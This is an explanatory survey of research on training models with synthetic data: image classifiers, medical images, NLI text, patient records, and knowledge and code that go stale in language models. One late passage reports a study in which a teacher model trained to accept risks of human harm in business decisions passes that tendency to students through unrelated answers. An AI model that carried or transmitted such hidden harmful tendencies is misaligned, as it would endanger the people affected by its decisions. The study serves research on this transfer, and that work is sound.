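To see which case applies to modern image generators, Odunlami and colleagues recreated part of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They took 1,300 images from each of eight categories, four of big cats and four of bears. A vision-language model captioned each image, and four generators used the captions as prompts. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated all 10,400 images. HunyuanImage 3.0 recreated only 1,000 because it was expensive to run, for a total of 32,200 synthetic images.

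A network trained to distinguish the real images from the generated ones did so almost perfectly. A perfect separator exists exactly when the two distributions do not overlap. One network's success on a finite sample cannot prove that they don't overlap, but it suggests that little of the real data lies within the generators' range.

Next they deliberately trained a bad classifier on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. Its error was up to 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. If the two kinds of image had overlapped much, the contradictory labels would have made these error rates impossible. No selection procedure based on synthetic data alone could have rejected this classifier.

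Results were much better with ordinary training, which used no inverted labels. The researchers trained 90 architectures from 14 families on generated images alone and measured each one's error on generated and real test images. For every generator, architectures with higher error on generated images also tended to have higher error on real ones. The relation was strongest for Qwen-Image, where a linear fit on the synthetic errors accounted for 92% of the variation in the real errors (r² = 0.92).

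This is good evidence that the worst case is rare in practice, although no one has fully explained why. It is weaker evidence that synthetic error can be used to choose between good models. The architectures varied widely in depth, width and design, and some of the correlation may come from networks that were poor at both tasks. In van Breugel and his co-authors' experiment with cancer records, synthetic scores ranked the classifiers incorrectly. The two errors could also be correlated and still differ by a constant amount. The real test images came from the same collection as the captioned ones, so the result doesn't show how errors change over time.

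### When the label relation changes

All of the guarantees in Odunlami et al. require labels to depend on inputs in the same way in real and synthetic data. Concept shift breaks this requirement, and the extra error it causes is simple to derive.

Let q(x) be the probability of repayment for an applicant with inputs x in the synthetic data, and u(x) the same probability in current data. If the model predicts repayment, its chance of being wrong is 1 − q(x) under the old relation and 1 − u(x) under the new one. If it predicts default, the chances are q(x) and u(x). Either way they differ by |q(x) − u(x)|. Averaging over the inputs in use gives

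error under U ≤ error on the same inputs under the old relation + Δ

where Δ is the average of |q(x) − u(x)| over those inputs. Ben-David and colleagues include a similar term in another of their bounds.

If the lender's inputs shifted to match current applicants but the old relation between inputs and labels still held, the model's error would be 8.4%. Adding Δ, which is 31.6 points, gives exactly the model's 40% error on current data. The bound is exact here because every change in the relation makes the model's predictions less accurate. Nearly all of the increase in error therefore comes from concept shift.

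To extend the guarantee for covered inputs, one has to add Δ twice. The trained model can do worse than expected by Δ, and the best possible classifier can do better by Δ, so

error under U − lowest possible error under U ≤ C √(ε + r) + 2Δ

*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a bound with a term of the same form, averaged over the training inputs, and calls this term "posterior drift". Neither Δ nor the constant 2 depends on n, so generating more synthetic data does not reduce this part of the bound. The bound is an upper limit, and the loss can be much smaller. A change in probabilities adds no loss relative to the best classifier unless it changes which answer is best. For the lender, that happens only when A and S disagree, which is where the model loses 20 avoidable points.

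Adding real data that follows the current relation between inputs and labels does not necessarily remove the error caused by synthetic data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) analyses a model trained on a random mixture of real and synthetic examples with the same inputs but different labelling functions. If a share p of the examples is synthetic, the best linear fit to the mixture lies a fraction p of the way from the real function to the synthetic one. Its squared error on real data therefore has a floor proportional to p² times the average squared difference between the two functions. Halving the synthetic share cuts this floor to a quarter, but collecting more data in the same proportions does not lower it. For a related kind of regression, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) derives an extra error term that disappears when the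 two functions are the same.

Li and Zou prove that the floor disappears if the model trains on all the synthetic data first and on the real data afterwards. The synthetic data then only provides a starting point, and the model moves away from it given enough real examples. But those examples must follow the relation that holds when the model is used. If the lender finished training on records from the source period, the model would still follow A.

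### Which input mismatches matter

When synthetic and real data share the same relation between inputs and labels, some differences between their inputs do more harm than others. *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues, 2025) compares differences in the mean (the average of each feature) with differences in the covariance (how much the features vary, and how they vary together) for linear regression with many features and many examples.

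When a model trains on synthetic data alone and the feature means are zero, its error beyond unavoidable noise is proportional to a sum of ratios. For uncorrelated features, each ratio is a feature's real variance divided by its synthetic variance. Suppose every real feature has a variance of 1, while half of the synthetic features have a variance of 1.9 and half have 0.1. The total variance is the same, but the excess error is about five times as large as it would be if each feature's variance matched, because the model has seen too little variation in half of the features to learn their effects accurately.

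If the model trains on real and synthetic data together, and the real dataset is not too small compared with the synthetic one, only the covariance matters, even though a difference in averages is often the easiest to notice. Rezaei and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total amount of variation, matching the real covariance is optimal in some settings.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 200 real images per class and 800 generated ones chosen from a larger pool. A network trained from scratch on the real images alone was 44.4% accurate. Adding randomly chosen generated images raised this to 49.4%, and choosing them to match the covariance of the real images raised it to 54.0%. The best rival selection method reached 52.8%. When the pool came from text-to-image generators, covariance matching was only about as good as the best rival. The theory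 treats each class separately, so these experiments are needed to show that it is useful for classification.

The analysis also assumes that the same regression coefficients produce the real and synthetic labels, and the researchers leave different coefficients to future work. This assumption fails for the lender. Each feature is already equally common in both datasets, so matching the covariance means selecting synthetic rows until A and S disagree in 44% of them, as they do among current applicants. The inputs would then match perfectly, but A would still be right in 83% of the selected rows where the features disagree, and a model trained on the selection would still follow A. It would be about 92% accurate on the selected rows and 60% accurate on current applicants.

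## Measured performance on real images, text and patient records

Theory gives conditions under which training on synthetic data works, but only experiments can show how much accuracy models lose in practice. The loss depends heavily on whether the developer trains on synthetic data alone or adds it to real data. None of the studies in this section measures performance on data from a later period, because their real test data comes from about the same period as the generator's source data or from an earlier one.

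### Classifiers trained only on generated images

ImageNet-1k has 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million training photographs. In *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, Bansal and Grover (2023) made a synthetic version of the same size with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator released in 2022. They put each category's name into 80 templates to produce prompts such as "a photo of a dog". They then trained five kinds of classifier from scratch on the real images, on the generated images, and on both. The classifiers trained on generated images alone were only about 30% accurate on real ImageNet photographs.

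These classifiers lost little further accuracy on test sets that differ from ordinary photographs, such as sketches. Bansal and Grover measure this as effective robustness, which is a classifier's accuracy on the shifted test set minus the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score by a straight line fitted to ordinary classifiers. Training on generated images alone gave an average effective robustness of 35.6 points, compared with 8.6 for training on both real and generated images. However, the measure overstates the robustness of weak classifiers. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions, the generated-only classifiers scored 49.9 points above the prediction despite poor actual accuracy, which is possible only if the line predicts an accuracy below zero.

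Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, compared existing models trained on generated images with similar models trained on real ones. They covered supervised models, which learn from labelled images; self-supervised models, which learn general features from unlabelled images; and multimodal models, such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions. In the table, the names of models trained on generated images begin with "Syn".

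| Model | Type | Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet | Detecting unfamiliar images (AUC) | Accuracy kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Supervised | 1.2 million | 80.1% | 0.86 | 34% |
| SynResNet50 | Supervised | 1.2 million | 42.9% | 0.70 | 5% |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 1.2 million | 76.8% | 0.84 | 36% |
| SynViT-B | Supervised | 16 million | 51.0% | 0.74 | 17% |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 142 million | 84.5% | 0.91 | 23% |
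| SynCLR | Self-supervised | 600 million | 80.5% | 0.88 | 9% |
| CLIP | Multimodal | 400 million | 68.3% | 0.76 | 13% |
| SynCLIP | Multimodal | 371 million | 55.1% | 0.72 | 4% |

The attack in the last column changes each pixel very slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. The models trained on generated images were much more vulnerable to it than the real-image models paired with them here. They were also less robust to ordinary noise and blur.

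The models trained on generated images did better on other measures. The self-supervised and multimodal ones relied on an object's shape and ignored its background about as well as models trained on real images. Most of the models trained on generated images were also well calibrated on ImageNet, and to some extent on a set of cartoons and other renditions. Their calibration was worse on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers find especially hard. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because the generators learned from web images, which include plenty of cartoons but few such photographs.

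SynCLR's 80.5% result relied partly on real data. Self-supervised models need a final layer to turn their features into category predictions, and Singh and colleagues trained that layer on real, labelled ImageNet photographs. The result therefore shows that generated images can teach useful visual features, but not that a developer can do without real labels.

### Newer image generators

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested whether better-looking images make better training data, using 13 open generators released between 2022 and 2025. They generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet categories, with only the category name as the prompt. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier on each generator's images, then tested it on real photographs and on more images from the same generator. The last column below gives the generator gap in percentage points.

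| Training images | Release year | Real test images | Synthetic test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% | 34.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% | 21.1 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% | 52.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% | 53.2 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% | 76.2 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% | 68.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% | 88.0 |

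A classifier trained on 100,000 real photographs scored 73.0% on the real test images. For classifiers trained on synthetic images, accuracy on real photographs fell unevenly with newer generators, while accuracy on synthetic images mostly rose. A developer choosing the generator with the best TSTS (train on synthetic, test on synthetic) score would have picked SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. The classifier trained on its images scored 99.2% on synthetic images and 10.3% on real ones.

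The decline also appeared in object detection and segmentation, which the researchers tested with five of the generators. In object detection, average precision was 20.2 after training on real images, 11.9 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.1 with Qwen-Image. In segmentation, the average overlap between the predicted and reference regions was 75.2%, 49.3% and 12.6% for the same three training sets.

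A lack of variety seems to be the main cause. When the prompt is just a category name, newer generators tend to put one clear object in the centre, against a plain or blurred background. Such images are easy to classify, which makes the synthetic test easy. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured coverage, the share of real images that have at least one generated image close to them in a vision model's feature space. Classifiers did better on real photographs when coverage was higher. The generated images mostly fit their labels, since classifiers trained on real photographs recognised them fairly well, but they left out much of the variation within each category.

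Texture is another weakness of synthetic images. The disadvantage of training on them shrank when classifiers saw only depth maps, which preserve shapes but remove colour and texture. It grew when classifiers could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The researchers also passed real photographs through the compression stage that many generators use and trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy fell only from 73.0% to about 70%, so compression alone explains little of the disadvantage of synthetic training.

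Replacing the category names with detailed captions of real photographs made the generated images more varied and improved accuracy, but did little to improve texture. *Fast and Useful* (Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues, 2026) shows how much prompts and guidance matter. The study used 500 generated images for each of 100 ImageNet categories and again tested ResNet-50 classifiers on real photographs. FLUX.2-klein is a newer generator with a slow base version and a fast version. The guidance numbers in the table equal w + 1 in the earlier formula, so a value of 1 means no guidance.

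| Generator | Guidance | Category-name prompts | Captions of real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.5 | 32.9% | 42.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2 | 52.1% | 57.3% |
| FLUX.2-klein base | 4 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| FLUX.2-klein base | 1 | 45.1% | 63.0% |

A developer who changed only the guidance setting could gain about 20 points with category-name prompts. With captions and no guidance, the newer generator beat Stable Diffusion 1.5. Newer generators therefore do not always make worse training data, but they do with short prompts and strong guidance, which suit someone who wants one attractive picture.

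Writing the captions requires real photographs, however, and training directly on 500 real photographs per category gave 77.1%, well above any result in the table. When a language model wrote the descriptions without seeing any photographs, the older generator again did better, with 50.2% against 42.9% for the FLUX.2-klein base without guidance.

Faster image generators can also produce worse training data. Developers make fast generators by distillation, which trains a model to produce in a few steps what a slower model produces in many. A classifier trained on images from the fast version of FLUX.2-klein reached only 8.4% accuracy on the full 1,000-category ImageNet. Increasing the number of training images per category from 100 to 1,281 did not change the accuracy.

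Bartkowiak and colleagues fixed much of this by changing only the first step of generation. They ran the slow version without guidance and saved the half-finished image at a chosen point. They then trained a small set of extra weights to take the fast version from the same noise to that point in one step, and switched those weights off for the remaining steps. Accuracy on the full ImageNet rose from 8.4% to 34.2%, and for another fast generator, SD-Turbo, from 12.7% to 32.1%. Slow generation with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and no guidance still did better, at 44.1%.

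Training only on synthetic images sometimes gives higher accuracy than training on real ones. On a set of pet breeds with only 3,680 real training photographs, a classifier trained on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 reached 65.5% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for one trained on the real photographs. The generated set had 500 images per breed, and both classifiers trained for the same number of steps. On two larger sets, the real images gave clearly better results, with 87.0% against 69.6% for car models and 79.3% against 37.3% for types of food. Plentiful generated images can make up for a shortage of real ones, but only if the generator depicts the differences between classes accurately enough.

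### Adding generated images to real ones

When Bansal and Grover trained on real and generated images together, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs stayed about the same as with real images alone, but it rose considerably on some shifted test sets. The table compares these gains with the Fréchet inception distance between each test set and the two kinds of training image. This distance compares the statistics of image features, and a smaller number means a closer match.

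| Test set | Content | Distance from real training images | Distance from generated images | Gain from adding generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 248 | 210 | About 15 points |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 225 | 190 | About 15 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs similar to ImageNet | 179 | 223 | About 0 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions | 224 | 255 | About 1 point |

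The large gains came on the two test sets that looked more like the generated images than the real ones. This is partly by design, since some of the 80 prompt templates were for sketches or other renditions. The generated images helped with a shift that the prompts covered, but hardly at all with unusual positions.

The combined training set was also twice as large as the real one, so some of the gain could have come from size. Size is unlikely to explain all of it, because the benefit also depended on what the generator had learned from images that ImageNet lacks. Images from a generator trained only on ImageNet helped less than images from Stable Diffusion, which had learned from a much wider collection. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on ImageNet also reduced the benefit on shifted test sets, even though it brought the generated images closer to the real training data.

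A developer who trains a model only on synthetic data usually wants the generator to copy the real data faithfully. When the training set also includes the real data, a faithful copy adds little, and useful differences from the real data become more valuable.

Singh and colleagues likewise found that a mixture of real and generated images gave the best robustness. Bartkowiak and colleagues found that the benefit depended on how much real data there was. Images from their repaired generators improved accuracy when real photographs were scarce. Adding those images to the complete ImageNet training set improved accuracy on sketches and renditions but slightly lowered it on ordinary photographs.

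*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes work on detecting military vehicles, of which there are few real photographs. Adding a large set of simulated images to a small set of real ones improved detection, and more varied simulated images improved it further.

### Medical images

Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026) reviewed 160 studies of synthetic medical images published between January 2020 and September 2025. Models trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than models trained on real images, while adding synthetic images to real ones modestly improved performance.

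| Training data, compared with real images alone | Measure | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | Dice coefficient (segmentation) | −10.2% |
| Synthetic added to real | Dice coefficient (segmentation) | +1.2% |
| Synthetic added to real | Classification accuracy | +4.3% |
| Synthetic added to real | Classification AUC | +4.0% |
| Synthetic added to real | Classification precision | +7.8% |
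| Synthetic added to real | Classification recall | +5.3% |

The Dice coefficient measures how well a predicted region, such as the area of a tumour, matches a reference region. It is twice the area the two regions share, divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 1. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that the model finds.

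These medians support mixed training over synthetic-only training, but only roughly indicate the size of the effect. The studies varied too much and reported their statistics too incompletely for a formal pooled estimate. Only 60 of the 160 studies had a low overall risk of bias. About three-quarters used generative adversarial networks, so the figures are weak evidence about the newest generators.

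### Text

Several experiments with synthetic text use natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Models often learn to answer "implies" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This shortcut fails on pairs like "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

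Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, expected synthetic data to strengthen this shortcut. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B to generate new examples in the style of MultiNLI, a large collection of human-labelled sentence pairs. They made six starting classifiers from Llama-2-7B, using between 0 and 391,722 MultiNLI examples, then trained each one further on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 examples, either synthetic or from MultiNLI. They tested the resulting classifiers on MultiNLI and on HANS, a test set built to expose this shortcut and two related ones.

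For classifiers that had seen little or no MultiNLI data, synthetic examples improved MultiNLI accuracy about as much as original ones, if there were enough of them. On HANS, original data usually helped more or did less harm. Zhang and Pavlick had predicted that MultiNLI accuracy would rise while HANS accuracy fell, but this happened clearly for only one of the six starting classifiers.

Their counts help explain why the damage was limited. Among examples whose hypothesis used only words from the premise, about 90% of the original ones and about 92% of the synthetic ones had the label "implies", so the generator had strengthened the correlation only slightly. Such examples were more than twice as common in the synthetic data, but still made up only about 1.5% of it.

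As a check, the researchers selected only synthetic examples in which the shortcut worked. Accuracy on the HANS examples designed to defeat the shortcut then fell towards zero. Synthetic data can therefore teach a harmful shortcut, but this generator's unfiltered output largely did not. The researchers tested one small model and one kind of shortcut, so other correlations could behave differently.

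In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned commercial language models on 10,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, another human-labelled collection. They replaced up to 500 pairs of each label with generated pairs. The total stayed at 10,000, so any improvement could not come from a larger training set.

They then tested the models on other collections. The "challenge" sets are those on which GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the "standard" sets are the rest. Each cell below gives average accuracy on the standard sets, then on the challenge sets.

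| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 83.0% / 64.8% | 79.2% / 76.9% | Not given |
| Human-labelled only | 79.6% / 59.6% | 81.4% / 65.9% | 82.5% / 59.5% |
| Some short, simple generated pairs | 83.3% / 58.8% | 83.6% / 64.4% | 83.6% / 56.5% |
| Some long, complex generated pairs | 82.2% / 60.9% | 83.5% / 68.7% | 83.8% / 58.2% |

Training on generated examples raised accuracy on the standard sets for all three models. On the challenge sets, short and simple examples lowered accuracy, while long and complex ones raised it for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash but not for Command R, which was trained on examples written by GPT-4o-mini.

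GPT-4o-mini scored only 58.4% on the challenge sets when the premises were long but the reasoning was simple, so length alone was not enough. The better examples required the model to connect several parts of a four-sentence premise, but they were also harder to label correctly. In a manual check of 50 pairs per method, 12% of the long, complex pairs had questionable labels, compared with 4% of the short ones. Stacey and colleagues kept only the generated pairs that the model labelled the same way in all eight attempts. This filter raised GPT-4o-mini's score on the challenge sets by 2.3 points when the pairs were long and complex.

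Fine-tuning on human-labelled SNLI pairs improved accuracy on SNLI but lowered it on the challenge sets by 5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash (first row of the table). The best generated examples recovered only about a quarter of that loss. A developer who cares mainly about difficult, unfamiliar text might have done better not to fine-tune. These models are well behind current ones, which may write harder examples without special prompting.

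### Patient records from another hospital

In *Evaluation of the Applicability of Synthetic Data*, Jang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a public synthetic dataset could help a hospital predict survival after surgery for colorectal cancer. A generative adversarial network had produced the dataset from records at three large Korean institutions. After removing incomplete records, the researchers had 30,683 synthetic patients. When compared using the 12 input variables that both datasets included, these patients differed greatly from 2,170 real patients at a fourth hospital.

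| | Synthetic patients | Hospital patients |
|---|---|---|
| Died within seven years | 6.3% | 19.9% |
| Perineural invasion (cancer spreading along nerves) | 0.7% | 29.4% |
| Adenocarcinoma, a type of tumour | 55.6% | 97.2% |
| Stage III cancer | 22.8% | 36.4% |
| No chemotherapy after surgery | 74.8% | 27.1% |

Nearly a third of the hospital's patients had perineural invasion, a known sign of poorer survival. It was more than 40 times as common there as in the synthetic data, where only 209 patients had it, so a model trained on the synthetic data had few chances to learn how it affects survival. This is an example of the coverage problem described in the previous section.

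The researchers sorted the hospital records by year of diagnosis and used 1,386 patients for training, 409 for tuning and the latest 375 for testing. They tried 12 settings, which combined two algorithms, three ways of handling the small number of deaths and two tuning goals. In each setting, they compared a model trained only on hospital data with several models that used synthetic data.

The main score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. A model that guesses at random scores about the share of positive cases, which was roughly 0.2 for deaths.

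| Training | Range of scores | Settings better than hospital-only | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital data only | 0.358–0.466 | – | – | – |
| Synthetic data only | 0.271–0.417 | 2 of 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Synthetic data, then hospital data | 0.412–0.539 | 8 of 12 | 4 | 0 |

The lower death rate in the synthetic data cannot alone explain why synthetic-only models did worse. A pure label shift would not change how the models rank patients, and the precision-recall score depends only on that ranking. Either the relation between patients' characteristics and survival must also have differed between the synthetic and real data, or the models must have learned it poorly from the synthetic data.

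Models trained on synthetic data and then fine-tuned on hospital data scored higher than hospital-only models in eight of 12 settings, but only four of these gains were significant. All four occurred with random undersampling, which discards survivors until the two outcomes are equally common. With only 1,386 training patients to begin with, undersampling left little hospital data to learn from, and the hospital-only models had their four lowest scores in these settings. In the other eight settings, adding synthetic data raised the score four times and lowered it four times, never significantly.

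The best fine-tuned model scored 0.539, compared with 0.466 for the best hospital-only model, which is some evidence of a real benefit. But both scores are the best of 12 results on the same 375 patients, of whom perhaps 75 died, so the difference could be partly luck. The predicted probabilities improved more consistently. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, was better after fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 settings, significantly in eight.

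The hospital-only models were also limited to the 12 shared variables out of the 48 in the hospital's records. A model that used all 48 might have gained nothing from the synthetic patients.

### Patient records from the generator's own population

Training on synthetic data alone worked much better in a study from Spain. Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues (2026), in *High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million-Patient Diabetes Cohort*, used the records of 908,673 people in Andalusia diagnosed with diabetes between 2003 and 2022. They fitted a generator to 80% of these patients and kept the other 20% for testing. Each run produced 800,000 synthetic patients, and about 700,000 remained after faulty records were removed.

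The models predicted whether patients with diabetes would develop chronic kidney disease, using each patient's history up to the diabetes diagnosis. On the real test patients, models trained on synthetic data had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.73 for models trained on real data. Ortuño and colleagues describe this as a drop of about 4%. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the drop is also about 13% of the real-data models' advantage over guessing (0.03 out of 0.23).

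The two kinds of model also relied most on broadly the same parts of a patient's history. When the researchers grouped test patients by year of diagnosis, the accuracy of both kinds improved similarly for more recent years, probably because the records had become more complete. The models trained on synthetic data were slightly less accurate throughout.

The generator was trained on data from patients diagnosed in every one of those years, so these yearly scores don't show whether training on synthetic data withstands change over time.

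The synthetic records also had some faults despite good average accuracy. Women were over-represented, and errors were much larger for conditions that affected fewer than 5% of patients. In the real data, men had higher rates of diagnosis in middle age and women had higher rates later in life. Some synthetic datasets reproduced this pattern well, while others with equally good statistical scores showed it at later ages or had implausible jumps.

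The difference between the Korean and Spanish results owes much to the choice of test patients.

| | Colorectal cancer study | Diabetes study |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the synthetic data | Three Korean institutions | 80% of the Andalusian patients |
| Real test patients | A fourth hospital | The other 20% of the same patients |
| Real training data used for comparison | 1,386 patients | Several hundred thousand patients |
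| Synthetic data alone | Usually worse than real data | Slightly worse than real data |
| Synthetic and real data together | Better in 8 of 12 settings | No improvement |

Ortuño and colleagues measured how well synthetic patients can stand in for the population they imitate, while Jang and colleagues measured whether synthetic patients from some hospitals can help at another. Jang and colleagues' result therefore combines the generator's errors with real differences between hospitals, and nobody can say how much each contributed without real records from the three source institutions. For example, the rate of perineural invasion might be low because the generator missed it, because the source records omitted it, or because the hospitals treated different patients.

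The studies also differ in their real training data. In the Spanish study, it was plentiful and came from the same population as the test patients, so synthetic copies contained nothing new. In the Korean study, the hospital data was scarce, but it was the only training data from the hospital where the model would be used.

The lender's example shows why it matters where the real data in a mixture comes from. Suppose the lender has 1,000 synthetic rows. If it adds real applicants from the source period, the best classifier on the combined data still follows A and scores 60% on current applicants, however many it adds. If it adds current applicants instead, the best classifier switches to S once there are more than 750 of them, and its score rises to 80%. With 10,000 synthetic rows, the switch would take more than 7,500 current applicants.

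## Language models trained on text written by models

Researchers call a language model that writes training text a teacher, and the model trained on that text its student. *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes an early example, Alpaca, which developers at Stanford made by fine-tuning an open model, LLaMA-7B, on text from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The teacher is the generator, and the text it was trained on is the source data, so a student can learn old content from newly written text.

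### The date of a model's knowledge

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date they stopped collecting training text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed that much of what a model has learned can be years older than that. The paper measured how well several models predicted monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose versions it predicts best.

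Models trained on the Pile, a text collection that includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, had an effective cutoff of that same month. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in the data were versions older than that copy, and most of these came from web crawls. New crawls contain many old pages, and deduplication software often misses copies that differ slightly. The Pile's developers had offset the effect of older versions by including their Wikipedia copy three times.

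*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's published cutoff date can also be too early, because the model's knowledge may extend a few months past it.

Model-written pages make dating harder still. If a model with knowledge up to 2023 writes a web page in 2026, a developer who selects recent pages will keep it, because it is dated 2026. Cheng and colleagues did not examine such pages, so it is unknown how far they move effective cutoffs.

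### Outdated code

Programming libraries change often, and their maintainers label functions as deprecated when they plan to remove them. PyTorch, for example, replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` and later replaced that with `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, had seven models complete 28,125 unfinished functions involving 145 such replacements. All seven produced deprecated calls, which the researchers trace to old code in the training data. Old code is plentiful because programmers eventually replace only 22% of deprecated calls, according to research cited in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025).

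Newer models have a similar problem with library versions. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks and asked them to state a version for each library they used. The median version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's cutoff.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Median release date of chosen versions | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
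| Kimi-K2.5 | April 2024 | July 2023 | 9 months |
| Qwen3-30B | December 2024 | May 2023 | 19 months |
| Qwen3-235B | December 2024 | March 2023 | 21 months |
| Qwen3.5-397B | January 2026 | June 2023 | 31 months |

The cutoffs in the table span 21 months, but the chosen versions all centre on the spring and summer of 2023. Some cutoff dates come from prompting the models, so the lags are approximate. Between 37% and 56% of tasks included a version with a known security flaw, and most of those flaws were public before the model's cutoff.

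Models from different developers also chose the same versions. For the library `requests`, 75% of all answers named version 2.31.0. The models could agree because they learned from one another's code, but Wang and colleagues did not test that. They argue that older versions appear more often in the training data, which could explain the agreement even if no model learned from another.

### What passes from teacher to student

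Few experiments test whether a student model learns facts tied to a date from its teacher. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used 809 questions about facts from 2026, which were too recent for their student, Qwen3-4B. They trained a teacher on the answers until it got 84.55% of them right. They then used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. The facts did not transfer to the student, whose accuracy fell from 11.25% to 9.64%.

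The training objective seems to be the reason. If p is the teacher's probability for a word and q is the student's, the two common objectives are

reverse KL = the sum of q log(q/p) over all possible words

forward KL = the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible words

On-policy distillation usually minimises reverse KL, which weights each difference between student and teacher by the student's probability, so an answer the student almost never gives has little influence on training, even if it is correct. Ordinary fine-tuning on text written by a teacher minimises forward KL on average. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the teacher gives the correct one 99% of the time while the student gives it 0.1% of the time. The gradient that raises the correct answer's score is about 86 times as large under forward KL as under reverse KL.

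Tang and Yang compared the objectives on invented facts, which were random tables that map two digits to a third. A student can answer questions about such a table only by memorising it.

| Who writes the training text | Objective | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Gemma-2-2B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Reverse KL | 10.95% | 32.95% |
| Student | Forward KL | 54.10% | 94.10% |
| Teacher | Forward KL | 54.05% | 93.00% |

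Teacher-written text can therefore pass on facts, at least artificial ones in small models. An older teacher's facts could plausibly displace newer ones in a student, but this remains an inference, because both experiments taught students facts that were new to them.

A model can pick up another model's tendencies from text that never mentions them. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of human harm in business decisions and another to avoid them. They then trained smaller models on each version's correct answers to the same science and reasoning questions. In test scenarios, Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harmful action 59% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31% after learning from the other. The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and one student showed almost none.

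The other teacher would have chosen differently for about 2% of the words in the answers. Leaving those words out of training reduced the gap between students by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B and 59% for Granite-4.1-8B. Tang and Yen studied attitudes to harm, not dates, but if associations from a particular period pass from teacher to student in the same way, deleting outdated statements from a teacher's text would not remove all of those associations.

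Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, observed that newer models influenced the behaviour of a model trained on older text. They trained talkie on English text published before 1931. To improve its conversation, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate its answers and then trained it on chats with Claude Opus 4.6. They write that such feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and an early version began to answer in the style of online list articles. They did not measure the size of the effect. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) adds that modern social values are hard to detect in a historical model because someone has to elicit and judge specific answers.

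*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) requires both the pretraining text and the instruction examples to date from before the cutoff. For examples written by a teacher model, the relevant date would be the teacher's training cutoff.

### Updating a model with accounts of new events

A teacher given new facts can also help to update a student. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, tested this with fictional events set between 2030 and 2035, such as typhoons and football tournaments, which no model could already have read about.

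1. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a set of facts about each event.
2. GPT-4.1 wrote news articles of about 1,000 words, and a checking step rewrote passages that contradicted the facts.
3. It also wrote questions, each with a preferred answer and a worse one. The worse answer could be outdated, invented or an unnecessary refusal.
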